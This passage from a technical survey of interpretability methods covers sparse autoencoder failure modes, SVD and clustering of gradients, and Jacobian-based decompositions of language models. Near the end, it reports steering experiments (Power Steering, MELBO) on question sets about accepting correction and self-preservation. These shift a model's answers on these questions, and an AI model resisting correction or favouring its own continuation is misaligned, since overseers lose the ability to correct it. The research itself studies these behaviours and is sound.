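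In feature absorption, the "lion" latent also encodes the word's first letter, and the "starts with L" latent doesn't activate on "lion" but still activates on other words with L. An encoder can easily produce this pattern. Let f be the direction for "starts with L" and g the direction for "lion". If the "starts with L" latent takes the dot product of its input with f − g, it gets 1 for a word that contains only f and 0 for "lion". Reconstruction is no worse, so the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. Someone who looked at a sample of the tokens that activate the latent would reasonably label it "starts with L" and miss the exception.

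*A is for Absorption* (2024) tests for this with first letters, because the right answer is known for every token. The test trains a linear probe, a classifier with access to the labels, to find the direction for a letter. It then looks for tokens on which the latents that best identify that letter fail. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probe at identifying first letters. In a case study, an absorbing latent had a causal effect on the model's use of the first letter while the supposed first-letter latent was inactive. Tuning the SAE's settings reduced absorption but did not remove it.

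*HiPACE* (2026) derives a bound for when absorption should occur. In a sweep of 507 synthetic cases, which varied the correlation between related features, the size of the hierarchy and the sparsity, absorption appeared in the regions the bound predicted.

Feature splitting happens when several more specialised latents in an SAE with a larger dictionary replace a single latent in a narrower one. For example, a latent for a letter might become one for capitals and one for lower case. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a standard way to count splits with the same first-letter task: a letter counts as split if adding another latent to the best one raises the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by more than 0.03.

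The narrower categories that splitting produces may be real, but splitting makes the list of latents depend on the chosen dictionary size. Lieberum and colleagues add that a wide SAE may use its extra latents for frequent combinations of features it already has, instead of finding new ones, because representing a combination with one latent lowers the sparsity penalty, as it did with the "lion" latent.

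### Dead latents and structured error

Many latents in a large SAE may never be active. With a ReLU or TopK, a latent that stays at zero has no effect on the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient and cannot recover. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. They mention an earlier SAE with 34 million latents, only 12 million of them alive.

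Gao and colleagues mostly fixed the problem of dead latents with two changes. They initialized each latent to read and write along the same direction, and they added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. With both changes, 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. The dictionary size k is therefore an upper limit on the number of live latents, and a comparison between methods should count only those.

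Reconstruction error is harder to get rid of. Gao and colleagues found that it falls predictably as dictionaries grow, but their best-fitting curve levels off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the remaining error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran published SAEs on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and subtracted each reconstruction from its activation. They then used 150,000 of the activations to fit a linear map from activation to error, and tested it on the rest.

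The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A linear probe predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. This suggests that SAEs consistently miss some subspaces of the activations. Simple shrinkage doesn't explain these results, because it would make the predicted error point almost exactly along the activation, and the measured cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

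The part of the error that the map could not predict is more worrying for plans to build larger dictionaries. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, it stayed a roughly constant share of the activations' variance as SAEs grew from about 16,000 latents to a million, so almost all of the reduction in error came from the predictable part. Larger SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

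Engels and colleagues tried a stronger encoder that searches for a good combination of latents. It cut the total error by 3% to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged, so the simple encoder is not the main cause of that part. They suspect that much of it does not consist of features that still lack a latent, partly because new SAEs trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part. That gap is small, and in some other layers the unpredictable error did fall as SAEs got wider. But there's no good reason to expect more latents alone to eliminate the error.

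### How much changes between training runs

SVD is repeatable when the singular values differ, but an SAE starts from random weights and its loss has many local minima, so two training runs can end with different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights.

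Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximise their average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the reading directions and the writing directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both similarities were at least 0.7. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the two runs shared only about 30% of their latents. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,000 latents, they shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

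Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. A single run therefore misses some interpretable directions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, but that its latents should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses.

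The amount of overlap depends on the design. It fell with more latents or more active latents per token, rose with longer training, and was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more detailed picture by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a close match, and unstable if at most 5% do. With K = 64, 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. They also compared other designs on the same layer:

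| SAE type | L0 | FVU | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.167 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.116 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.138 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.108 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.098 | 50% | 11.8% |

FVU is the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained. The L1 design is by far the most stable but reconstructs worst at a similar L0. Among the TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents lowers the error and makes the dictionary less reproducible. The triangle shows one way this can happen, since at K = 2 the true dictionary no longer has a lower error than the rotated one.

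More training made fewer latents unstable, but in the main setting the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. These latents matter less than their number suggests. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them also did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for how rarely they are active.

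The individual directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, but they stayed within mostly the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues ran SVD on the writing directions of the unstable latents in one SAE. The leading singular vectors captured the unstable latents of other SAEs nearly as well as those of the original SAE.

A synthetic test shows how this could happen. Gerasimov and colleagues built activations with 32 entries from 100 known features, 80 of them in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. On average, 1.6 of those 20 features were active at once in two dimensions, so many sets of directions in the plane could describe the data about equally well. SVD has the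 same ambiguity when two singular values are equal. The three features in the triangle don't have this ambiguity because they never occur together.

When labelling latents, it makes sense to train a second SAE and trust individual labels mainly where the latent reappears. Where it doesn't, a claim about the shared subspace may still hold, but it can be fairly weak. In GPT-2, the unstable directions had an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they really use, of 59% to 65% of d, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. That space is much larger than the plane in the synthetic test, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

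## What do SVD and clustering of gradients find?

SVD and sparse autoencoders both work from the activation matrix X, so neither can distinguish directions that later layers use from directions they don't use. Gradients contain some of that information. Let G be the n × d matrix whose rows are the activation gradients g of n tokens. SVD applies to G exactly as it does to X, but the components have a different meaning.

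### The average gradient outer product

Write the SVD of G as UΣVᵀ. The same algebra that linked SVD to the covariance matrix gives

A = GᵀG/n = VΣ²Vᵀ/n

so the right singular vectors of G, which are the columns of V, are the eigenvectors of A. The matrix A is the average over tokens of ggᵀ, a d × d table of the products between the entries of g. Its name is the average gradient outer product.

A small step ε along a unit direction v changes one token's loss by about ε(g·v). The average of (g·v)² over all tokens is vᵀAv, which equals λ when v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. Each eigenvalue is therefore the mean squared sensitivity of the loss along its direction. SVD of gradients ranks directions by how sensitive the loss is to changes along them, whereas SVD of activations ranks them by how much the activations vary.

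The idea comes from engineering, where a simulation may have hundreds of inputs and each run takes a lot of computation. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, call the span of the leading eigenvectors the active subspace, a term they take from a 2010 thesis by Russi. They illustrate it with the function exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂). Its gradient is always a multiple of (0.7, 0.3), so A has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and the function is constant along the perpendicular direction (0.3, −0.7). Ranking the two inputs separately would show only that x₁ matters more. Engineers still use the method to find the influential parameters of a simulation, as in *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics* (2026).

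Unlike PCA, the active subspace method doesn't subtract the mean. If an output is a dot product a·h, its gradient is a for every token. Subtracting the average gradient would leave a matrix of zeros and lose a, the only direction that affects the output.

With SVD of gradients, a token's coefficient on a component v is g·v, the sensitivity of the token's loss to v, which doesn't depend on how much of v its activation contains. The top k components give the best rank-k reconstruction of the gradients, but they may reconstruct the activations very badly.

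### An output that reads one of three features

Take the triangle of three features in two dimensions again, and add an output that reads only the first direction, through a ReLU:

y = ReLU(v₁·h)

The gradient of y is v₁ when v₁·h is positive and zero when it is negative. There are three distinct activations:

| Activation h | v₁·h | Output y | Gradient of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
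| v₂ | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| v₃ | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 0) |

A third of the rows of G are v₁ and the rest are zero. G therefore has rank one, and its only component with a non-zero singular value is exactly v₁, with eigenvalue 1/3. SVD of the activations could not single out any direction because the variance was the same in all of them. An SAE could find all three features but could not show that the output uses only one. SVD of the gradients finds that one but gives no sign of the other two.

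This works only because the output depends on a single direction. Suppose instead that the output y is the sum of three ReLUs, one for each feature. The gradient at each activation is then the active feature's direction, so G is identical to X, and SVD again returns an arbitrary perpendicular pair. If the first ReLU has three times the weight of the others, the top component is v₁, but the second has to be (0, 1), which isn't a feature. Using gradients changes how SVD ranks directions, but the directions must still be perpendicular.

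Gradients also point along the direction that the model reads, which may differ from the direction that represents the feature. If two features f₁ and f₂ are 60 degrees apart, a layer that reads f₁ without interference from f₂ gives gradients that are 30 degrees away from f₁, as the singular vector of an attention head was.

### A network that computes x²

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, uses a small network to show how misleading activations can be. The network approximates x² by passing a single number x through ten ReLU units and summing their values, weighted by a vector of output weights w. The activation a is a point in ten dimensions, but the output w·a depends only on its position along w.

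If the units had no bias terms, all the activations would lie on two rays from the origin, one for positive x and one for negative x. Such a network can only produce a V-shaped function, so approximating x² well requires biases, but much of the two-ray structure seems to remain with them. PCA on the activations of a trained version gives two dominant components, which span roughly the same plane as the two rays. These components describe how ReLUs respond to positive and negative inputs, and neither is the direction w.

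The gradient of the output with respect to a is w for every input, so SVD of the gradients finds the direction of w from a single example, as long as their mean is not subtracted first. If the loss is the squared error (w·a − x²)², its gradient is 2(w·a − x²)w, which still lies along w but is zero wherever the network outputs exactly x².

Finding w in the small example doesn't require gradients, because w is simply the network's output weights. The post addresses this with a larger case, in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions in superposition. Each function needs ten neurons, and the results go to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. Gradients reach the neurons only through the output weights, so they span at most 10,000 of the 40,000 dimensions. SVD of the gradients could therefore rule out at least 30,000 dimensions that have no effect on the output. But it can return at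 most 10,000 perpendicular directions within the remaining space, too few to give each of the 80,000 functions its own. The small example shows that gradients can identify the subspace that matters, but it doesn't show that their singular vectors would be individually meaningful in a language model.

### Zeros, targets and badly predicted tokens

In the triangle, the gradient is zero at h = v₂, because v₁·h is −0.5 and a small change to h leaves it negative. But adding a full v₁ to h raises the dot product to 0.5 and the output from 0 to 0.5. A gradient is only a first-order approximation, so it misses any effect that starts beyond a threshold. The gradient is also close to zero for a unit that has levelled off at its maximum, even though that unit may have contributed a great deal to the output.

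Averaging over many tokens helps only if the output responds on some of them. Constantine and colleagues warn that sampled gradients may miss the true directions when a function varies only in a small region, and give a step function in many dimensions as an extreme case. In a language model, this could happen with a behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers. Even if the sample includes the phrase, the eigenvalue will be small because it is an average over all tokens. A direction with a sensitivity of 1 on one token in a thousand, and 0 elsewhere, has an eigenvalue of 0.001, compared with 1/3 for v₁ in the triangle.

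The components also depend on which quantity is differentiated. If the output in the triangle were ReLU(v₂·h), the same activations would give v₂ and hide v₁. For a language model, this quantity is usually the loss on the token that actually came next, and a different next token would give a different gradient. Differentiating a whole later activation instead gives the Jacobian between layers and avoids the need to choose a target token.

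Using the loss creates a further problem, because badly predicted tokens have much longer gradients. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This is −0.01 when p = 0.99 and −0.95 when p = 0.05, so the second gradient is 95 times as long as the first, other things being equal. Since A averages squares, one such badly predicted token counts as much as about 9,000 well-predicted ones. The leading components could therefore mostly describe typing errors, random strings and other text that the model can't predict.

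Dividing each gradient by its length gives every token equal weight, so a gradient that is nearly all noise counts as much as a large, informative one. The eigenvalues also no longer measure sensitivity in units of loss. Clustering methods normally divide by length anyway, because they compare gradients by direction.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Gradient clustering rescales each gradient to length 1, calculates the cosine similarity between every pair, and puts similar ones in the same group. The output is a list of groups of examples, not a set of parts that add up to each gradient. Suppose a token that uses one mechanism has the gradient (1, 0), a token that uses another has (0, 1), and a token that uses both has (0.71, 0.71). The third gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the others. A clustering method has to group it with one of them or give it a group of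 its own, whereas an additive method can write it as 0.71 of each. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which splits a network's weights into additive parts, makes the same criticism, that clustering gradients "does not decompose them".

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known use of gradient clustering in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They proposed that a language model's abilities consist of discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that larger models learn more of them. To look for quanta, they clustered tokens by parameter gradients. They reasoned that if a model uses the same internal module to predict two tokens, the gradients for that module's weights should be similar, and the gradients for unused modules should be near zero.

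They used the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings, and 10,000 tokens from the test set of the Pile, a large collection of text. They kept only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning the model gave the right answer a probability of at least about 90%. A model can't have a mechanism for a prediction it gets wrong, and they also suspected that very easy predictions more often relied on a single skill. They left out tokens the model could predict by copying an earlier phrase, because these didn't group together in early tests. They also excluded the gradients of the embedding weights, which may reflect the input and output words more than the computation between them.

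Spectral clustering then grouped all 10,000 tokens using a table of their pairwise similarities. This method treats the table as a network of links between tokens, uses eigenvectors to give each token a few coordinates, and runs k-means on those coordinates. Many, but not all, of the 400 clusters showed a coherent behaviour. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason. A few were more abstract, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence, where the predicted numbers differed. For a model trained on children's stories, one cluster contained only predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another seemed to involve choosing a noun mentioned earlier in the story.

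Michaud and colleagues also tested whether cluster sizes followed the power law that their theory predicts. They expected a slope of −1.08 and measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is weak support for the theory, because on an artificial dataset with 500 known tasks the same procedure gave a slope of about −1.1 when the true value was −1.4, an error larger than the gap between the predicted and measured slopes. Tokens from the same artificial task did have more similar gradients on average, which is better evidence for the clustering itself. Michaud and colleagues describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable, and call its assumption of one skill per token "likely unrealistic".

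Later work reused the clustering method more than it confirmed the theory behind it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) clustered contexts by Pythia-70M's activations, its gradients, or both, and then traced which SAE latents were involved in each cluster. It found latents for known behaviours such as continuing a sequence and copying an earlier pattern, but calls the evaluation of its clusters an important open problem. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) groups tokens in Pythia models by a related measure of how each token's loss responds to changes in the model. It finds that the clusters depend on settings such as the number of neighbours, but persist when those settings are changed within reason. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that quanta discovered after training often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that treating them as independent ignores how skills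 build on one another.

A small arithmetic experiment gives clearer evidence that gradients can help identify skills. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) trained a model to add three-digit numbers and tried to group the examples by skill. Clustering the loss curves separated the skills for different output digits but failed to recover carrying. Splitting the changes in loss along separate directions in weight space, then clustering examples by their curves along each direction, did recover it. The skills were known in advance, so this comparison is more convincing than looking through clusters and finding that many make sense.

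### Sparse components of gradients

Sparse dictionaries can also be applied to gradients, as *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) did for Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions and responses. Fine-tuning changed only small added matrices with 2.2 million weights in total, and each document contributed one gradient with respect to those weights.

In some directions, a tiny change in the weights alters the loss a lot, and these directions would dominate any decomposition of the raw gradients, whatever the documents were about. To correct for this, Rosser estimated this curvature, projected the gradients onto 6,800 directions, and divided each entry by the square root of its curvature. Rosser then rescaled every gradient to length 1 and learned 500 components, with a sparsity penalty so that each document used only a few.

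To score a component, Rosser took the 20 documents that used it most and averaged the cosine similarity between their original gradients. Only five of the 500 components scored above 0.5, and only 43 scored above 0.1. Rosser considers most of the 500 to be noise or overly broad mixtures. The top five corresponded to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. These are types of task rather than subjects such as history or science, which suggests that the gradients reflect how the model responds more than what the text is about. But the training data consisted of instructions for different tasks, and Rosser notes that more natural text might give other components.

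Some problems familiar from SAEs reappeared. Grammar correction was spread over three of the top 50 components and code generation over five, much like feature splitting. The results also depended on the sparsity penalty. When it was ten times weaker, a typical component drew on about half of the documents and mixed unrelated tasks, and when it was ten times stronger, every coefficient was zero. *ELROND* (2026) also decomposes gradients, using both PCA and a TopK SAE, but for image generators.

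### Gradients collected during training

The rows of G can also come from successive training steps instead of different tokens. The post *Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates* tried this on a small network learning to recognise handwritten digits. Its author saved the parameter gradient at each of about 2,000 training steps and ran SVD on random samples of 300 to 400 of them. Across ten runs with 400 samples, an average of 92.5 singular values were above 10% of the largest. The author had expected close to 2,000 if nothing interesting was happening, and suggested that the components might represent stages in learning.

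The main weakness is the baseline. A matrix with 400 rows has at most 400 non-zero singular values, so 92.5 is about 23% of the possible number, not 5%. The author did check that the sampled directions covered most of the other steps, but gradients also tend to shrink during training, which can make the count low even if the steps have no direction in common. One commenter gave the example of 1,000 perpendicular steps, with step n having size 1/n. The singular values are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and only ten of them reach the 10% cut-off. The author agreed that random matrices would probably make a better comparison.

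A second commenter described a similar analysis of a network that groks modular arithmetic, meaning that it memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. The analysis apparently used saved weights instead of gradients, with 400 samples of 226,825 numbers each. Only five singular values passed the cut-off. The largest component seemed to represent memorisation, since subtracting it from the model improved performance on new examples. The other four were hard to interpret, even though researchers already knew the network's algorithm in detail, so the commenter doubted that purely unsupervised linear methods would help much with interpretability. For the same reason, I would count this result against SVD more than I would count the handwritten-digit result in its favour.

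*Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) compares a matrix of the gradients during training with a matrix of the updates that the optimiser made to the weights. The standard optimiser AdamW mixes in earlier gradients, rescales each entry and shrinks the weights, so its updates can point in quite different directions from the gradients. Xu trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and ran SVD on windows of 20 checkpoints. Xu then shifted the attention weights slightly along a component and measured how much this changed the sensitivity of the correct answer's score to the input, relative to a shift in a random direction.

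In networks trained on one operation, the effect of components from updates peaked at about 9 times that of random directions for addition and 3 to 4 times for the other operations. Components from gradients peaked at 121 to 220 times, averaged over three runs. When one network learned four operations together, components from updates did worse than random directions, while components from each operation's own gradients reached 20 to 45 times the effect of random directions. Summing the gradients of several tasks can hide the directions that matter for each one. For example, (3, 1) and (−3, 1) add up to (0, 2), which is far from both.

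Xu calls the large single-task effect near-tautological because the gradient and the measured sensitivity are built from the same derivatives. On addition, the latest gradient alone, with no SVD across checkpoints, scored 648, while the top SVD component from a window of 20 scored 212. The multitask result is more informative than the single-task ones, although it comes from one small architecture.

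Xu also ran SVD on the gradients of 512 separate examples at a single checkpoint, after subtracting their average. The top component was nearly perpendicular to the average gradient, with a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.35, yet the top three components had a strong effect. Differences between examples therefore contain directions that the average gradient misses. Storage is a practical obstacle, since the gradients of 512 examples would take up about 2 terabytes for a model with a billion parameters.

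Finally, Xu tested whether the components were necessary for learning. Removing the top three components from the attention gradients barely changed how long the model took to grok addition. Keeping only those three cut the time from 3,358 steps to 1,525, but keeping three random directions cut it to 1,425. The speed-up came from restricting the number of directions, and which directions were kept made no clear difference.

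### Gradients of a fitted predictor

Recursive feature machines also use the average gradient outer product, but they differentiate a separate predictor rather than the language model. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced them after finding that a trained layer's weights closely track the average gradient outer product with respect to that layer's input. One can compute this matrix for any differentiable predictor, including a kernel machine, which predicts from an example's similarity to the training examples. The method alternates between fitting a kernel machine and using its average gradient outer product to determine which directions should count most when measuring similarity in the next round.

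*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) applies this to language model activations and uses the eigenvectors as concept directions. In the version that *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes, each prompt is labeled 1 if it contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The predictor learns to predict the label from the activation, and the top eigenvector of its average gradient outer product becomes the concept's direction. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the method chooses the sign that makes the coefficient correlate positively with the label.

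Unlike an ordinary linear probe, this method can handle labels that depend on the activation nonlinearly or on several directions at once. If a concept is present whenever h₁ is either very high or very low, a linear probe may fail to detect it, but the gradients of a good nonlinear predictor still lie along the first axis. The gradients at high and low h₁ point in opposite directions, but they don't cancel because the outer product ggᵀ is the same for g and −g.

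However, the result describes how the label depends on the activations, and the language model may not use that dependence. In the triangle example, suppose someone labels the activations by whether they contain the second feature and fits the predictor ReLU(v₂·h). The average gradient outer product returns v₂ exactly, even though the output, ReLU(v₁·h), does not respond to that feature. Drechsel and Herbold also start from labelled concepts, but they differentiate the language model's own loss.

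## What does decomposing the Jacobian between layers find?

By the chain rule, the loss gradient at an earlier activation is a weighted sum of the rows of the Jacobian J, with weights that depend on the correct next token. The Jacobian itself keeps every row separate, and its SVD, J = UΣVᵀ, returns directions in pairs:

Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ

A small push of size ε along vᵢ in the earlier activation moves the later one by about εσᵢ along uᵢ. In the earlier example, h′ = (h₁ + h₂, h₁·h₂) at h = (2, 5), J has rows (1, 1) and (5, 2). The first pair is v₁ = (0.92, 0.39) and u₁ = (0.24, 0.97), with σ₁ = 5.5. Pushing h by 0.01 along v₁ moves h′ by about 0.055, mostly in its second entry. A push of the same size along the perpendicular direction moves h′ by only about 0.005.

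SVD of loss gradients gives only the input half of each pair. With a Jacobian component, a person can examine both the texts in which v is strong and how adding v to the activations changes later layers.

### One set of components from many Jacobians

A transformer is nonlinear, so its Jacobian J depends on the input. To get one set of components for the whole model, a method has to combine many Jacobians, and the way it combines them affects the result. Suppose that raising h₁ by 1 raises some entry of h′ by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The two effects cancel in the average Jacobian, but they still add 1 to the first diagonal entry of the average JᵀJ, because that entry is a sum of squares. Averaging JᵀJ therefore favours directions with a large effect even if the effect varies between contexts, whereas averaging J favours those with a consistent effect.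 JᵀJ is the sum of the gradient outer products for all the entries of h′, so its average extends the average gradient outer product from one output to many.

In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues combined PCA with the average of JᵀJ in a method called the local interaction basis. The method runs PCA on a layer's activations, drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the rest to variance 1. In these coordinates, it averages JᵀJ for the map to the next layer, finds the eigenvectors of that average and drops those with almost no effect on the next layer.

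A case with three directions shows why both steps matter:

| Direction | Standard deviation | Effect per unit | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |

PCA ranks direction a first because activations vary most along it, even though a barely affects the next layer. The Jacobian alone ranks c first because the next layer is most sensitive to it, but activations hardly vary along c. The combined method accounts for both variation and sensitivity, and it ranks b first.

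On small networks trained for modular addition and image classification, this basis gave components that interacted more sparsely between layers than PCA components did. On language models, it didn't substantially improve interpretability or sparsity, and using Jacobians to the final layer instead of the next one changed little. A plausible reason for the language model results is that the method returns at most d components and only rotates and rescales the space, so it can't represent features in superposition.

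### Why the first derivative is not enough

Deep causal transcoding tries to get around this limit with higher derivatives. It adds a vector θ to the activations at one layer and records the change Δ(θ) at a layer about ten layers later, averaged over token positions and prompts. Random pushes tend to fade as they pass through a network, so a wide gap between the layers filters out directions that the later computation ignores. The method then models the change as a sum of m components:

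Δ(θ) ≈ α₁f(v₁·θ)u₁ + … + αₘf(vₘ·θ)uₘ

Each component has an input direction v, an output direction u, a strength α and a shared response function f. The three versions of the method use f(x) = x, f(x) = x² and f(x) = exp(x) − 1. The method fits the components by matching the derivatives of Δ at θ = 0. Fitting them on random values of θ would be slow, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to every v.

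The linear version depends only on the first derivative, which is the average Jacobian, and SVD factors it. As with the covariance matrix, SVD is guaranteed to recover the true directions only if they differ in strength and are perpendicular, here on both the input and the output side.

The triangle of three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees shows both the problem and the remedy. Suppose the later layer responds to a push through each feature separately:

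Δ(θ) = f(v₁·θ)v₁ + f(v₂·θ)v₂ + f(v₃·θ)v₃, with f(x) = exp(x) − 1 = x + x²/2 + …

The first-order part is v₁(v₁·θ) + v₂(v₂·θ) + v₃(v₃·θ), which equals 1.5θ for every θ. The Jacobian is therefore 1.5 times the identity matrix and, like the covariance of the activations, has no preferred direction.

The second-order part replaces each dot product with half its square. For a vector θ of length 1 at angle φ, the component of the second-order response along θ is half the sum of the cubes of the three dot products, which equals ⅜cos 3φ. At 0 degrees, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the component is 0.375. It falls to 0 at 30 degrees and −0.375 at 60 degrees. Its maxima are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, which are the directions of the three features, so the second derivative identifies all three even though the first derivative identifies none.

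In general, the second derivatives of Δ form a three-way table of numbers, which the quadratic version of the method decomposes. Known algorithms can recover directions that aren't perpendicular, provided no two overlap too much. One algorithm is guaranteed in theory to work even when there are more than d directions, but it is far too slow for a language model, so the method uses a faster one.

The exponential version uses derivatives of every order by making pushes of a fixed size R. It looks for pairs (u, v) where the change Δ(Rv) has a large component along u, and it penalizes pairs that resemble each other. It needs only ordinary forward and backward passes, but it has not been proven to find the right directions. If R is tiny, the Jacobian dominates and the triangle's ambiguity returns, and if R is very large, the result depends on high-order terms that are probably noise.

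A comparison on the 7-billion-parameter chat model Qwen1.5-7B tested linear, quadratic and exponential versions of the method, with pushes applied at layer 10 and changes measured at layer 20. Each version produced 512 directions from 2 to 16 prompts. The test picked each version's best direction on a validation set, then measured how far it shifted the model's preference between two opening words on 100 new prompts. The exponential version did best at every sample size, followed by the quadratic version and then the linear one. Computing the Jacobian for only 32 random combinations of the later layer's entries gave better directions than computing it exactly.

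This ranking agrees with the theory, but it comes from one behaviour in one model. It is based on only the best of 512 directions, so it doesn't show that the other 511 correspond to anything the model represents. The exponential version needed modestly more computation than the exact Jacobian: ten rounds for 512 directions took 5,120 backward passes, compared with 4,096.

### Power Steering

The linear method takes much less compute to find only a few components. Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, find the top right singular vectors by power iteration, the repeated multiplication that also finds PC1. Each round multiplies a candidate v by J and then by Jᵀ, and automatic differentiation can do both without building J. They call the method Power Steering and say it takes about as much compute as 15 forward passes for each pair of layers.

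That figure is approximate. In the post *Power Steering*, it comes from five rounds of three passes each, but the post's code uses one forward and three backward passes per round for a single vector. Finding twelve vectors at once requires either batching or more passes. Even so, the method takes little enough compute to cover a whole model. For one prompt on Qwen3-8B, computing twelve vectors for every pair of layers took about 30 minutes on eight A100 processors.

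Ayyub and Strand tested Power Steering on Qwen3-14B with seven sets of questions about risks from advanced AI. They compared it with contrastive activation addition, which subtracts average activations on opposing prompts, and with MELBO, which searches for a push of fixed size that changes a later layer as much as possible. Power Steering is the linear approximation of MELBO. Power Steering and MELBO both steered answers more strongly than the contrastive method and transferred better between question sets. Power Steering nearly matched MELBO when measured by the score of the first answer token, and did slightly worse when a language model judged full answers.

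The post gives more detail for two of the question sets, on accepting correction and on self-preservation, using 60 evaluation prompts from each. MELBO and Power Steering each produced twelve vectors, and the author chose one from each method after looking at results on the evaluation prompts. There was only one contrastive vector, so some of the reported advantage over the contrastive method may come from picking the best of twelve. The contrastive vector never stopped the model from giving a clear answer, while strong pushes along the other vectors often did.

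The chosen Power Steering vector ranked ninth. In the maps of Qwen3-8B, lower-ranked singular vectors sometimes changed the model's predictions more than higher-ranked ones. A singular value measures how much a tiny push moves the later activation, and much of that movement may not affect the output. SVD also does not determine the sign of each vector, and many vectors changed behaviour with only one of the two signs.

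The small base model Qwen3-1.7B was given problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" after a few examples with bare answers. It followed the examples by giving only an answer, and was right about 6% of the time. One vector, found in a search over 378 pairs of layers, made it write out the steps and raised accuracy to 90%. The same vector raised accuracy on problems with three variables from 6% to 85%, but lowered it on hard word problems from 79% to 68%. The model could already multiply, so the vector seems to trigger a way of handling this format.

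Linear Jacobian components thus did worst in one comparison and nearly as well as a nonlinear method in another. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Power Steering used single prompts and a handful of leading directions, and was compared with MELBO rather than the exponential version of deep causal transcoding. A few strong directions can be useful for steering even when the full set of singular vectors doesn't match the model's features.

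### An exact linear map for one input

An ordinary Jacobian J predicts the effect of small changes in an activation h, but Jh equals the later activation h′ only for certain kinds of function. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, changes how software computes the derivative so that Jh equals h′.

The trick works one nonlinear step at a time. Many models use the function x·s(x), where s(x) is a gate between 0 and 1. At x = 2, s is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true derivative there is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 rather than 1.76. If we treat the gate as a constant, the derivative is 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 gives the output exactly. Golden freezes the gates, the attention weights and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps in this way. This produces one matrix per input token, called the detached Jacobian. Multiplying each matrix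 by its token's vector and adding the results gives the model's final activation, with a relative error of about one in a million at standard numerical precision.

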